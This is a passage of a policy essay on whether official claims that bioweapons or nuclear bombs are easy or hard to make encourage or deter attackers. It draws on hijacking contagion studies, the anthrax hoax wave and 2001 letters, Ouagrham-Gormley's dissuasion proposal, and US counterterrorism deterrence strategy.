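Failed hijackings had no such effect, and hijackings of one type did not encourage the other. Many failures also made the news, so coverage alone does not seem to explain the pattern. Would-be hijackers apparently responded to proof that the method worked. The best-known example was the hijacker called D. B. Cooper, who parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in November 1971 and was never found. More than a dozen people tried similar hijackings within about a year.

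The pattern could have another cause, such as a period of lax security, which would let more hijackers succeed and might also tempt more people to try, without any of them copying the others. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own study, which used 826 hijacking attempts worldwide between 1947 and 1985 to estimate the time until the next one. They too found that attempts became more frequent after several hijackings close together, but only if those hijackings had succeeded.

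They also found that new attempts became less likely after early 1973, when American airports installed metal detectors and stationed police at passenger checkpoints. Deterrence by denial would predict this drop. But the security measures and new laws in the study, taken together, reduced hijackings by people without a political cause and had no significant effect on hijackings by terrorists. The results on imitation may therefore not apply to terrorists either.

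Research on American mass shootings suggests that news coverage can by itself encourage attacks. The economist Michael Jetter estimated that an average amount of news coverage caused about three mass shootings in the following week, or 55 percent of those in the sample. His method relies on changes in coverage unrelated to shootings, which makes a hidden common cause less likely. But a killer who wants fame may learn from the coverage only that he can get it, since everyone already knows that guns work.

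An official's statement that a weapon is easy to make is weaker proof than a hijacker's escape with the money. Based on Holden's results, such a statement would probably have less effect than a successful attack.

### The anthrax warnings

In November 1997, during a dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections, Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a bag of sugar on a Sunday television programme to show how little anthrax could kill a large part of a city's population. Cohen was talking mainly about a government with a weapons programme, and the sugar showed how much harm an attack could do more than how easy it would be. But a viewer could have concluded that an amateur must be able to obtain something so small and ordinary.

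Three months later, on 18 February 1998, the FBI arrested Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with links to white supremacists, near Las Vegas. He had allegedly threatened to release "military-grade anthrax", but the material proved to be a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. Democracy Now!'s *Chemical Weapons in the U.S* reported that he was already on probation for illegally obtaining plague bacteria. Carus's *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (1998) reports that investigators in the plague case found no evidence that he had planned any harm. Harris, too, apparently wanted to warn Americans about the threat of Iraqi germ weapons.

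Tucker (1999) wrote in *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* that the first wave of anthrax hoaxes followed Harris's arrest. Tucker, who directed a project that kept a database of such incidents, thought sensational coverage of Harris had popularised anthrax among potential perpetrators.

The FBI's yearly totals cover cases involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. The bureau gave Congress the earlier figures in 1999. *Testimony of James F. Jarboe, Section Chief, Counterterrorism* gives the figures for 1999 and 2000.

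| Year | All cases | Biological cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 37 | no figure |
| 1997 | 74 | 22 |
| 1998 | 181 | 112 |
| 1999 | 267 | 187 |
| 2000 | 257 | 115 |

The right-hand column's figures for the last two years are for threatened biological releases, which may be a slightly narrower category. Carus, a researcher at the National Defense University, also warned that the FBI's numbers are hard to interpret because American law counts ordinary bombs and grenades as weapons of mass destruction, though he thought the bureau had probably left those out.

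His own count, from public sources, supports this. He confirmed 180 twentieth-century cases in which somebody used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent. Of these, 153 date from the 1990s, and 137 of the 180 were threats or hoaxes. A terrorist group acquired an agent in only eight cases.

### What the hoaxes measure

Biological cases increased by 90 in 1998 and all other cases by 17, so a general increase in police attention to exotic weapons cannot easily explain the difference. But the hoaxes do not show that anyone had come to believe an anthrax attack was easy.

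A hoaxer needs people to take the threat seriously but needs no opinion about how hard anthrax is to make. *1999 WMD Terrorism Chronology* (Cameron, Pate and colleagues, 2000) lists a high-school student in New York State whose threat kept about 700 pupils in quarantine for nearly ten hours. He reportedly wanted the day off. If public claims that anthrax is easy to make contributed to such hoaxes, they probably did so by making the threats more believable to the victims.

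The authorities' response also made hoaxes more rewarding. Firehouse's *Anthrax Scares* describes telephone threats in California that emptied two courthouses and kept 1,500 people in quarantine for hours, and gives an estimated cost of $500,000 per incident. Anyone who saw this on the news learned how much disruption one call could cause. Hoaxers may therefore have been responding to reports of earlier hoaxes as much as to Cohen or Harris.

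The timing partly fits that explanation. Cameron and colleagues date the American wave from October 1998, eleven months after Cohen's broadcast and eight after Harris's arrest. On 30 October, clinics in Indiana, Kentucky and Tennessee received letters that supposedly contained anthrax, according to the Centers for Disease Control's *Bioterrorism Alleging Use of Anthrax and Interim Guidelines for Management* (1999). Those letters look like a more immediate trigger for the threats that followed than Cohen's broadcast the year before.

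Yet the sources disagree on when the wave began. The trade-magazine article *Anthrax! Scary, Costly, Real* (1999) says the FBI examined more than 20 anthrax threats in the last quarter of 1998. If the true number was close to 20, most of the year's 112 biological cases must have come before October, which would support Tucker's view that the hoaxes began after the arrest. A monthly count would help settle this.

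It is also impossible to isolate the effect of any single warning, because officials had been talking about the subject for years. The General Accounting Office noted in *Combating Terrorism* that Congress and the press were hearing claims about "the ease or difficulty" of such an attack. By then the president was proposing to spend $10 billion a year on counterterrorism.

Increased reporting is a serious rival explanation. Before 1998, a receptionist who opened a silly letter might have thrown it away, and a police officer might have filed it as a prank. After months of warnings, both were more likely to call the FBI. This effect can be large. Seven years after the real anthrax letters of 2001, American postal inspectors responded to 2,893 incidents in a year, according to ABC News' *White Powder Scares Cost Law Enforcement Time, Money*. Officials said that thousands of emergency calls came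 from people who had merely found powder on a countertop or in a mailroom.

The location of the incidents helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations. Of the 83 anthrax incidents that Cameron and colleagues recorded worldwide in 1999, 81 took place in the United States, where most of the publicity had been. The compilers thought that fear and publicity had made further incidents there more likely. They also acknowledged that they relied on online news reports, and that American local papers were the easiest to find. That bias probably exaggerates the American share, but it seems unlikely to explain nearly all of it, since the same database includes 69 incidents of other kinds abroad.

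Hoaxes also tend to involve whatever weapon is in the news. Tucker found an earlier peak in 1986, when chemical hoaxes followed the second series of deliberate poisonings of the painkiller Tylenol. Hoaxers apparently chose whatever substance was most frightening at the time, which after 1997 was anthrax.

The number of people who tried to get anthrax would be a better test of whether the warnings encouraged attackers. Tucker reports that efforts to acquire chemical, biological and similar materials had grown since 1985, but much less than threats and uses had. In the 1999 data, 82 of the 83 anthrax incidents were hoaxes, and the other was an attempted acquisition. Cameron and colleagues saw no significant trend that year towards attacks meant to cause mass casualties.

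This is some evidence against a large effect on real attackers, though a secret project may go undiscovered for years. Such counts also weight every incident equally. For example, the 1999 chronology lists al-Qaeda's biological programme as a single reported attempt, alongside the case of the student who wanted a day off school.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing real anthrax to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people. The attacks could be seen as the result that critics of the warnings had feared, since officials had spent four years telling the public how deadly anthrax was.

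The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the American government and had access to high-security laboratories. Peter Bergen, in CTC Sentinel (2026), repeats the bureau's finding that Ivins acted alone. Ivins died in 2008, so no court tested the case against him.

If the FBI was right that Ivins sent the letters, he had the expertise that al-Qaeda was then struggling to recruit and a job that gave him access to the material. He knew from experience how hard the work was, so he could have learned almost nothing about his chance of success from a politician's remark on television. The letters carried slogans such as "Death to America", apparently to make the sender look like a foreign terrorist, and a public that already expected such an attack would have been more likely to believe it. Publicity about the danger may therefore have increased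 what an attacker stood to gain, even one who had no use for claims about feasibility.

In 2005, before the FBI named Ivins, Leitenberg wrote that the quality of the material set the letters apart from anything a terrorist group had managed. He argued that nobody could tell what the letters implied about international terrorists until investigators identified the sender and excluded a link to American biodefence research. The FBI later concluded that the sender worked in that research.

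The letters were also a highly publicised success, and such successes encouraged imitators among the hijackers Holden studied. The letters had imitators too, but they sent hoaxes. In December 2001 the FBI reported that about 40 people faced charges for anthrax hoaxes and threats in recent months. No comparable series of letters with real anthrax followed in the United States, presumably because few people who might have wanted to copy Ivins could do what he did, whereas a hijacker in 1972 needed little more than a ticket and a weapon.

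Ivins's expertise did not produce a high death toll either. Bergen points out that the gunman who attacked an Orlando nightclub in 2016 had no training from any terrorist group but killed 49 people, about ten times as many as Ivins.

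## The proposal to discourage bioweapons by publicising how hard they are

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has argued for more than a decade that biological weapons are much harder to make than officials usually say. Few people, for example, could have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, which the FBI attributes to Bruce Ivins. She wants governments to publicise this difficulty, which she argues could discourage states and terrorist groups from trying.

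Ben Ouagrham-Gormley set out the policy in a 2013 article. In its abstract, reproduced in Pandora Report's *Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Bioweapons Proliferation*, she describes existing biodefence efforts as "more persuasive than dissuasive", because the official account of the threat emphasises what the weapons could do and neglects how hard they are to make and use. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) provided the supporting history. Her 2024 essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative used the same argument against deterrence by denial.

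### Why she thinks the weapons are hard to make

The worst obstacle to building a nuclear weapon comes at the start, because the materials are rare. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that for biological weapons it comes later. A determined buyer can often get the materials and equipment because they have ordinary civilian uses. But living organisms mutate, react to handling, and may behave differently at each stage of the work. Scientists learn to cope with this through years of practice, and the practical skill they gain, called tacit knowledge, can hardly be passed on in writing.

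Specialist experience matters in other fields too. In a published discussion of the book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), the historian Alex Spelling cites a case from the American nuclear programme. In the early 2000s the government tried to reproduce a foam for Trident missile warheads after many of its specialists had retired, and ran into technical problems and rising costs. Philip Egert, another reviewer, mentions a bird flu experiment that critics feared terrorists could copy from an eight-page journal article. A large team had spent ten years preparing the experiment and four more carrying it out.

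A weapons programme also needs several kinds of skilled scientist and engineer to work together, and managers who get them to share what they learn. Secrecy makes this harder. The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons, forces any programme into hiding, and the programme's leaders then tend to separate the teams and restrict what each may know. One team may never hear that another has already solved the problem it is working on. She therefore thinks the treaty damages illegal programmes even though it has no inspectors. She wants inspections as well, however imperfect, because a programme that has to stop or move may lose some of its know-how.

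Officials have mostly presented biological weapons as easy to develop. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, intelligence assessments have described the process as fast and straightforward since the mid-1980s, and politicians, journalists and biosecurity experts have repeated this so often that people rarely question it. D'Agostino and Martin, in *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, report a prominent forecast from December 2008, when an American commission (not the presidential panel that looked into al-Qaeda's laboratory) judged that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, a review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, the biosecurity physician Adalja (2015) admits to having presented the standard account "countless times" in lectures, though with the caveat that the work takes a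 lot of tacit knowledge.

She wants officials to talk systematically about the barriers instead, including the decades of work, the failures and the weapons' unpredictable effects. Specialists at a Nuclear Threat Initiative workshop in November 2023 similarly listed a "narrative about the intricacy and unpredictability" of bioweapons among the tools for dissuading states. Her evidence that calling bioweapons easy does harm is Zawahiri's memo. She writes that al-Qaeda considered bioweapons "precisely because" of claims that they were easy, but the memo doesn't support so strong a claim.

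### What past programmes achieved

Her stronger evidence is the record of programmes that had money and talent and still disappointed their sponsors.

| Programme | Duration | Result, by her account |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 years, at an estimated $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs, but no missile to deliver the agents |
| Soviet Union | About 60 years, at a cost of billions | Weapons based on known diseases, but no new engineered ones |
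| Iraq | 1974 to 1996 | Large quantities of agents, but no effective weapon |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 1990 to 1995 | Failure at every stage |

The Soviet case includes her best example of tacit knowledge. Moscow asked a facility called Vector to develop a production process for its smallpox weapon. Vector's director was a smallpox expert and the staff included experienced virologists, but at first they could not do it. Scientists from the facility that had designed the weapon had to train them on site, and even then the work took five years. The American programme recruited from leading universities and laboratories, but none of the recruits had worked on such weapons before. Former members told her they took about 20 years, from 1942 to 1965, to learn how to handle the agents they experimented with.

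Iraq had oil money and technical support from many countries, but it lacked experts for several stages of the work, and its political leaders interfered in technical decisions. Aum Shinrikyo had wealth, members with scientific training, and protection from police scrutiny because it was a religious organisation. It failed for much the same reasons as Iraq.

These cases show that access to equipment is a poor guide to what a programme will achieve. How far they show that biological attacks are hard depends on what counts as success. The political scientist Jacques Hymans accepted most of her argument but complained that the book never made clear what success meant, and she replied that a footnote did. She counts a weapon as working if it can cause mass casualties when delivered, and by that standard only the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded. That count is hard to reconcile with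 the Japanese army's deliberate spreading of disease in China during the Second World War.

Hymans was more worried about attackers who need less than an army does. An army wants a weapon that is precise, predictable and safe for its own troops, while someone who only wants to kill may not care about those things. He pointed to the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk, which he thought might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that this was an accident involving an unfinished product. That is a fair point about what counts as a weapon, but it does not answer Hymans's worry that mass killing may be easier than making a weapon that meets military requirements.

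Her definition also leaves out small attacks. It excludes the religious cult that deliberately made people ill in Oregon in 1984, and it counts South Africa's programme as a failure, although Hymans noted that the programme produced the assassination weapons it was supposed to make. An official could therefore honestly say that mass-casualty weapons are hard to make, but not that every biological attack is hard to carry out.

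Another reviewer, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, thought the Soviet programme was so badly run that its failure to engineer new diseases is little evidence of whether a better-run programme could succeed. She also writes that al-Qaeda never created a research laboratory, although two official inquiries concluded that it had. A government that built a campaign on her history would need to be more careful, because people could stop believing the rest if one exaggeration were exposed.

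More importantly, evidence that bioweapons are hard to make does not show that hearing about the difficulty stops anyone. The Americans and Soviets knew better than anybody how hard the work was, and both continued for decades. Al-Qaeda abandoned its chemical project as wasted effort, but only after trying it, and then turned to biology. No programme in her essay ended because its leaders had heard how often others failed.

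### The dispute with deterrence by denial

The rival policy is to build defences good enough to make a biological attack pointless. Parthemore and Weber (2021), in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*, argue that the technology of the Covid-19 pandemic has made this more feasible than ever. Both had worked on biological defence at the Pentagon. They want early warning from routine genetic sequencing, followed quickly by tests, drugs and vaccines. South Korea developed one Covid test in two weeks. One American vaccine candidate was ready for clinical trials in just over a month. Its discovery, testing and approval took about 11 months, instead of the usual ten years or more.

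In the simple model of an attacker's choice, such defences reduce the payoff, and they also protect people if deterrence fails. Parthemore and Weber consider the threat of nuclear retaliation a risky way to deter biological attacks and less likely to work, and they would stop using it. They still want the defences to be visible, and cite exercises that the United States and South Korea held between 2011 and 2015 partly to make North Korea question the value of an attack.

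Official interest has grown since then. In March 2026, the National Defense University posted INSS's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence*, a study sponsored by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. According to DVIDS's *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*, officials at the launch discussed how to create a "denial defense", and the Pentagon hopes the world will come to see biological weapons as "strategically futile". Besides denial, the plans include tracing attacks and holding the attackers accountable.

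Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that the United States is not ready and that claiming it is ready invites attack. The first claim is well supported. During the pandemic, American authorities were slow to identify the virus, gave confusing advice and lost the trust of much of the public. BioWatch, a network of sensors for detecting biological attacks, still produced false alarms after two decades. In 2024 officials said that manufacturers could make 125 million doses of bird flu vaccine within 130 days. At two doses each, that would cover about 62 million people, less than a fifth of the population.

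It is less obvious how a false claim of readiness would invite an attack. An attacker who believes the claim expects less from an attack, and one who doesn't believe it learns little that the pandemic hadn't already shown. Any harm probably comes from what officials say alongside the claim. To justify the spending, they tend to say that the weapons are cheap and simple and that somebody will eventually use them. An attacker who doubts that the defences work may still remember what officials said about the weapons.

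A rival government may also mistake defensive work for a weapons programme. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives an example from the Second World War, when Allied intelligence reasoned that Germany must have a biological weapons programme because it had many skilled biologists. That fear helped to start the American programme, although Hitler had in fact banned such weapons. But suspicion does not always lead to a weapons programme. German scientists kept warning that the Allies were working on biological weapons, and Hitler still kept the ban.

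Her remedy is to put biodefence under a civilian health agency and present it as protection against all outbreaks. This might prevent honest mistakes, but it would do less about Russia, which has spent a decade accusing American-funded laboratories in former Soviet states of making weapons. She expects Russia to distort whatever the United States does.

Advocates of denial do not seem to have answered her directly. The closest they came is a caveat that Parthemore and Weber published three years before her essay. They conceded that denial would be credible only if Americans and their leaders were "united in confronting biological threats", but they blamed the failures of the pandemic largely on politics and thought the tools had worked. That distinction helps her case more than theirs, because an attacker will judge the whole response, including the politicians, and the United States cannot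 buy political unity as it can buy tools.

Parthemore and Weber also want leaders to announce that the tools now exist, and to pay for the research that would make the announcement credible. Without that funding, the announcement would be the kind of bluff she warns about. INSS's *Bold New Bioweapons Part 2 Bold Bolstering of Deterrence and Defense* suggests a better approach: demonstrating defences as well as talking about them. An attacker can learn more from a successful exercise than from a speech, although a failed exercise would also reveal weaknesses in the defences.

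The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley supports faster detection and better vaccines, and mainly objects to the Pentagon running this work and to officials advertising it as deterrence. DiEuliis and Giordano (2026), in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, say denial is insufficient by itself and also want to disrupt hostile programmes, which is close to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reason for wanting inspections.

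### The argument that pandemic weapons are useless

Emma Curran and Nir Eyal, two ethicists, make a different case for dissuasion in the same collection, one that does not rely on difficulty. They assume that scientists may one day be able to make diseases far more contagious and deadly than natural ones. They advise telling governments that such a weapon would be useless even if it worked.

The argument is that a highly contagious disease would probably spread back to the country that released it, even from the other side of the world. No government that cares about its citizens, or even just its own leaders, could risk using it. Rival governments would know this, so threatening to use it would not deter them. Nor would a country need such a weapon just because its rival had one. Owning one would only create a risk of accident or theft.

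Curran and Eyal consider several ways a government might get around this reasoning. It might cultivate a reputation for madness so that others took its threats seriously, but that would require years of damaging recklessness. It might set up a system to release the disease automatically if it were attacked, but then a false alarm would be catastrophic. It might also vaccinate its own people first, but they point out that a vaccine that protected 97 percent of people could still leave 3 percent dead, or three million people in a country of 100 million. They admit that this risk might not stop a government facing the destruction of its whole population, or one with a nearly perfect vaccine.

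The concession about vaccines is a problem for deterrence by denial, because better vaccines make an attack on a country less rewarding but also make it safer for that country to release a disease itself. Curran and Eyal doubt that any government could secretly vaccinate everyone in advance with a vaccine it knew to be extremely effective. Still, a suspicious rival could interpret the rapid vaccine production that Parthemore and Weber recommend as preparation for an attack.

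The obvious historical objection is that the Soviet Union developed a smallpox weapon even though smallpox is contagious. A smallpox vaccine existed, so the case fits their exception, and they are writing about future diseases that would be much harder to stop. Still, the case shows that a government may think the exception applies to it. *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* warns of another exception, genetic weapons that could harm some populations and spare others. Curran and Eyal think it is unclear whether anyone could make such a weapon in the foreseeable future, if ever.

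Their argument could influence a government that is considering such a weapon and wants its country to survive. It might be most useful when generals or scientists are pressing for a programme and a cautious minister needs a reason to refuse. They answer the complaint that governments must already know all this by saying that each also needs to know that the others know it, which is a good reason to say it publicly.

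The message would not dissuade a group that wants to kill as many people as possible, because the lack of control is part of the appeal for such a group. In their contribution to the collection, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane therefore propose influencing the incentives of states, but keeping materials and expertise away from apocalyptic groups. One expert they quote says there were once 3,000 such groups with names. Curran and Eyal suggest spreading their message through a video campaign, which would also reach these groups and could create an attention hazard. They also suggest international meetings and visits to individual countries, which would carry less of this risk.

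### Whether attackers would believe officials

Officials have an obvious motive for saying that a weapon is hard to make, so an attacker might ignore them when they do. The attacker might still believe an official who says the weapon is easy to make, because that official seems to be admitting a weakness.

Some invented figures show how much more "easy" could change an attacker's belief than "hard". Suppose an attacker thinks a weapon is equally likely to be easy or hard to make, and assumes that officials mainly want to discourage people. Such officials would say "hard" 95 times out of 100 if the weapon were hard to make, and 80 times out of 100 if it were easy. Hearing "hard" then raises the attacker's belief that the weapon is hard to make only from 50 to 54 percent, since 95 ÷ (95 + 80) = 0.54. The officials would say "easy" the rest of the time, which is 20 times out of 100 if the weapon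 were easy to make and 5 times if it were hard. Hearing "easy" therefore raises the attacker's belief that it is easy from 50 to 80 percent, since 20 ÷ (20 + 5) = 0.80.

But officials also have a motive to make frightening claims, which help raise money. Suppose the attacker thinks officials would say "easy" 75 times out of 100 if an attack were easy and 60 times if it were not.

| What the attacker thinks officials want | Belief that it is easy, after hearing "easy" | Belief that it is hard, after hearing "hard" |
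|---|---|---|
| To discourage attackers | 80% | 54% |
| To raise money | 56% | 62% |

In the second case, "hard" is more believable, because the official appears to be arguing against a bigger budget. The credibility problem is therefore real, but it depends on how cynical the attacker is about government. Zawahiri seems to have taken his enemies' repeated worries at face value.

According to Egert's review, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book reports that Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, speculated that Americans were calling bioweapons easy to make as a trick to lure terrorist groups into pursuing them. Some of al-Qaeda's leaders suspected the opposite, that American talk of danger was meant to scare Muslims away from the subject. Attackers may therefore distrust either message, but both groups still tried to make such weapons despite their suspicions.

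Whether attackers believe the message also depends on who delivers it. Much of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes from interviews with people who worked on the Soviet and American programmes. A retired scientist describing years of personal frustration has less reason to lie than a defence minister. Yet she wants government officials to deliver the message systematically, and attackers would easily recognise that as a coordinated campaign. Officials might do better to leave the history to historians and stop saying that the weapons are easy to make. That would remove most of the harm she describes, and it wouldn't depend on attackers believing officials.

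If officials do speak, publicising the failure rate would probably discourage attackers more than publicising the expense. To offset the claim that an attack is easy in the earlier example, officials would have to cut the perceived chance of success by a little more than half, or raise the perceived cost from 5 to more than 16.

Describing the barriers to bioweapons can also help attackers work out how to overcome them. Zawahiri already understood that expertise was the main problem, and he responded by looking for a specialist. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that one specialist is not enough might have discouraged him, or he might have tried to hire more.

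### What the message could cost

Montgomery raised a version of the diversion argument. If biological weapons are so difficult, he asked, why not let enemies waste effort on them and watch for signs of what they intend? He recalled that in the late 1970s the United States knew the Shah's government was exploring the use of lasers to enrich uranium, but allowed lasers to be exported to Iran because officials had concluded that the technique would not work.

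Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that tolerating such work would encourage something the United States is committed to preventing. She also pointed out that biological weapons are difficult but not impossible, that American intelligence has a poor record of judging other people's programmes, and that a programme most needs time and stability. The last point is persuasive because she has shown how long the learning takes. It also limits what officials can honestly say, since a patient and well-organised government might overcome the barriers.

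The message would fail if the barriers to making bioweapons fell. A government that had publicised those barriers for years would then have to either repeat a false claim or drop it, and attackers might notice if it suddenly stopped making the claim. Researchers already disagree about whether AI is lowering the barriers. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that threat assessments underrate tacit knowledge, while a Belfer Center paper warns that AI tools can substitute for some of it.

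Another fear is that reassuring talk would weaken support for defences. But in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) say that the Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has stayed roughly flat for 20 years, despite repeated alarm about Iraq, Syria and new technology. If alarm did not raise the budget, less alarm might not cut it much. Alarm may have kept the budget from falling, though. Parthemore and Weber complained in 2021, during the pandemic, that the Pentagon wanted to cut nearly 45 percent from its main programme for reducing biological threats abroad.

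Many of the same defences also protect against natural outbreaks, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would justify them on that basis. Arnold and Mauroni share her dislike of nightmare scenarios but would probably object to this approach. They complain that vague talk of "biothreats" already lets defence money go to natural disease when it should go to countering deliberate attacks.

### States and small groups

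A government has scientists who can check a discouraging claim, so an accurate one may influence it. But it can also sustain a programme through decades of failure, and its reasons for continuing may have little to do with the chance of success. Yassif and colleagues mention fear of a rival's programme and bureaucratic pressure. Evidence that its rival has no programme might persuade such a government more than an explanation of how the need for tacit knowledge makes bioweapons hard to develop.

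A small group, by contrast, has little expertise of its own, so what outsiders say may affect it more, and it cannot easily wait ten years. Egert argued that terrorists constantly trade off time, money and effect, and he asked why a group would struggle with a biological weapon that might never work when explosives give a quick result on a day of its choosing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agreed that this might be a reason for terrorist groups not to bother with biological weapons. She also noted that Aum, the only terrorist group her book studies, had the resources and stability to operate more like a state than most such groups.

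This is a problem for her proposal because the groups easiest to discourage, those with no scientists and a familiar alternative, are also the least likely to succeed with a biological weapon. Persuading them may do little to prevent a biological attack and, as the diversion argument implies, may send them back to guns and bombs, which could do more harm. A rich and patient group like Aum may have a higher true chance of success, which would make dissuading it more valuable, but it also has the money and time to find out for itself how hard bioweapons are.

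## Nuclear terrorism and the American effort to make attackers expect failure

The biggest obstacle to making a nuclear bomb, unlike a biological weapon, is getting the material. American experts have argued in public since the 1970s about whether a small group that had the material could build a bomb. After 2001, American officials also began trying to convince terrorists that a nuclear attack would fail or disgrace them.

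### Whether a small group could build a bomb

Theodore Taylor, a physicist who had designed American nuclear weapons, was the best-known expert to say that a small group could build a nuclear bomb. In 1974 he and the lawyer Mason Willrich published *Nuclear Theft*, a book about the risk that somebody would steal nuclear material and the safeguards needed to prevent it.

Brian Jenkins, who studied terrorism at the RAND Corporation, was more interested in whether anyone would want to build a nuclear bomb than in whether they could. In *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism*, Jenkins (1977) compared experts' estimates of how many people it would take. A former weapons designer, evidently Taylor, asserted that a few people, "possibly one person working alone", could build a crude bomb within weeks of getting the material. Another expert thought three or four people more credible. A third told the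 National Council of Churches that it would take at least six people, highly skilled in very different fields. Jenkins pointed out that this range was narrow, since even the most sceptical of the three had described a group that might exist.

Thirty years later, in RAND's *Nuclear Terror* (2007), he recalled that people who designed bombs had tended to think terrorists could make one, while people who built them doubted it, because building one took more than equations on paper. A 1964 government experiment is consistent with both opinions. According to *Protecting Sensitive Information* (Boyd, 2011), officials asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from published literature. The officials judged the design workable, which dismayed many of their colleagues, but the physicists did not have to find the nuclear material or build anything.

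Jenkins deliberately wrote "it could be done" to separate what was possible from what anyone had decided to do. In 1977 he knew of no terrorist or criminal group that had tried to get nuclear material for a weapon. The government recorded 288 threats and violent incidents at American nuclear facilities between 1969 and 1975, 240 of which were bomb threats. His explanation was that terrorists "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead".

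### What the warnings were for

Taylor's warning that a bomb was easy to design had a practical purpose, because it gave the authorities something definite to do, which many warnings about biological weapons do not. If a bomb is impossible without stolen material, guards and careful accounting can prevent one, however well known the design becomes. Some people wanted more than better guards, and one author whom Jenkins quotes thought that no affordable measures could prevent terrible misuse in a world committed to nuclear power.

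Jenkins called himself a "prudent agnostic". He did not know whether terrorists would ever use nuclear weapons, but he wanted heavy security and a slow approach to using plutonium as a fuel. In practice, he and Taylor asked for much the same measures.

In 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the following decade "more likely than not" (quoted in Trager and Zagorcheva), but none came. In *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (Jenkins and Lauder 2016), Jenkins argued that the danger was overblown, while John Lauder, a former CIA official, thought it was growing. But Jenkins also thought that securing existing weapons and material, and keeping states from getting nuclear weapons, would largely deal with terrorists too. Governments can secure the material without settling how easy a bomb would be to build.

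Fear of nuclear terrorism also affected policy beyond the physical security of weapons. Jenkins recalled in 2007 that officials began to treat far-fetched scenarios as working assumptions after the September 11 attacks, and that the United States invaded Iraq to destroy weapons that turned out not to exist.

Jenkins also came closest to objecting that the warnings publicized the idea of nuclear terrorism. In 1977 he complained about sensational titles such as "Nuclear Hijacking: Now Within the Grasp of any Bright Lunatic". But he did not think terrorists needed the press to give them the idea, and he warned against assuming that they had overlooked it. He worried more that the word "nuclear" frightened people so much that a hoax, or even a failed attack on a reactor, could serve a group nearly as well as a bomb.

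In *The Consequences of Nuclear Terrorism* (1979), Jenkins wrote that people had exaggerated how easy it was to murder thousands. In *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (2008), he warned that fear, encouraged by many in government and the media, had in effect already made al-Qaeda a nuclear power. His objection was mainly about what attackers stood to gain, whereas Zawahiri's memo concerned where they got the idea.

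In 1979 the government tried to suppress an article on the hydrogen bomb and instead signaled to everyone that it was worth reading. It sued to stop the *Progressive* magazine from printing the article, which Howard Morland had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The magazine had sent the manuscript to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Hugh DeWitt, a government physicist whom Boyd quotes, thought readers would have quickly forgotten the article if the department had simply answered "no comment".

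### From "will not work" to a new kind of deterrence

The Bush administration declared in its 2002 *National Security Strategy* that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists. Trager and Zagorcheva list three reasons given by critics of deterrence: terrorists are irrational, they are willing to die, and nobody knows where to retaliate.

Davis and Jenkins partly agreed in their 2002 RAND study, *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*. They thought the word "deterrence" too limiting and too naive, and accepted that deterring fanatics might be impossible. But a terrorist organisation also depends on people who are not fanatics, and Davis and Jenkins proposed influencing them. Trager and Zagorcheva later quoted the remark about naivety as an example of the view they were attacking. They agreed that ordinary deterrence could work on the less committed parts of a network,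 but mainly argued that a state could deter even the most highly motivated terrorists from some actions by threatening their political goals. They thought this approach had by far the best chance of breaking up the global terrorist network.

By 2006 the government had changed its position. It announced a "new deterrence calculus" in its counterterrorism strategy, to deter terrorists and their supporters from contemplating an attack with weapons of mass destruction or, failing that, to dissuade them from carrying it out. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses the two words in the opposite order. For *U.S. adapts Cold War idea to fight terrorists*, Schmitt and Shanker (2008) interviewed more than two dozen senior officials about what this meant in practice. The officials had looked for something that al-Qaeda valued the way a government values its cities, and settled on its reputation among Muslims. If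 its leaders expected an attack to look like the shameful murder of innocents or, better still, an embarrassing failure, they might not order one.

The three works together propose a different message for each part of a network.

| Whom to influence | Message | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | The attack will fail embarrassingly, or Muslims will condemn it | Officials in Schmitt and Shanker |
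| Would-be suicide attackers | Respected clerics say there is no heavenly reward, and your family will be dishonoured | Officials in Schmitt and Shanker |
| Governments that might help | Helping terrorists get such weapons will bring military force | Davis and Jenkins |
| Local armed groups | You will lose the political concessions you have won if you work with al-Qaeda | Trager and Zagorcheva |

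The last message comes from the southern Philippines, where the government had met some of the demands of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front. Trager and Zagorcheva thought that threatening to withdraw these concessions was the best way to keep the group from helping al-Qaeda. This threat also addresses the problem of retaliation, because a government can withdraw a political concession without having to find the group's members.

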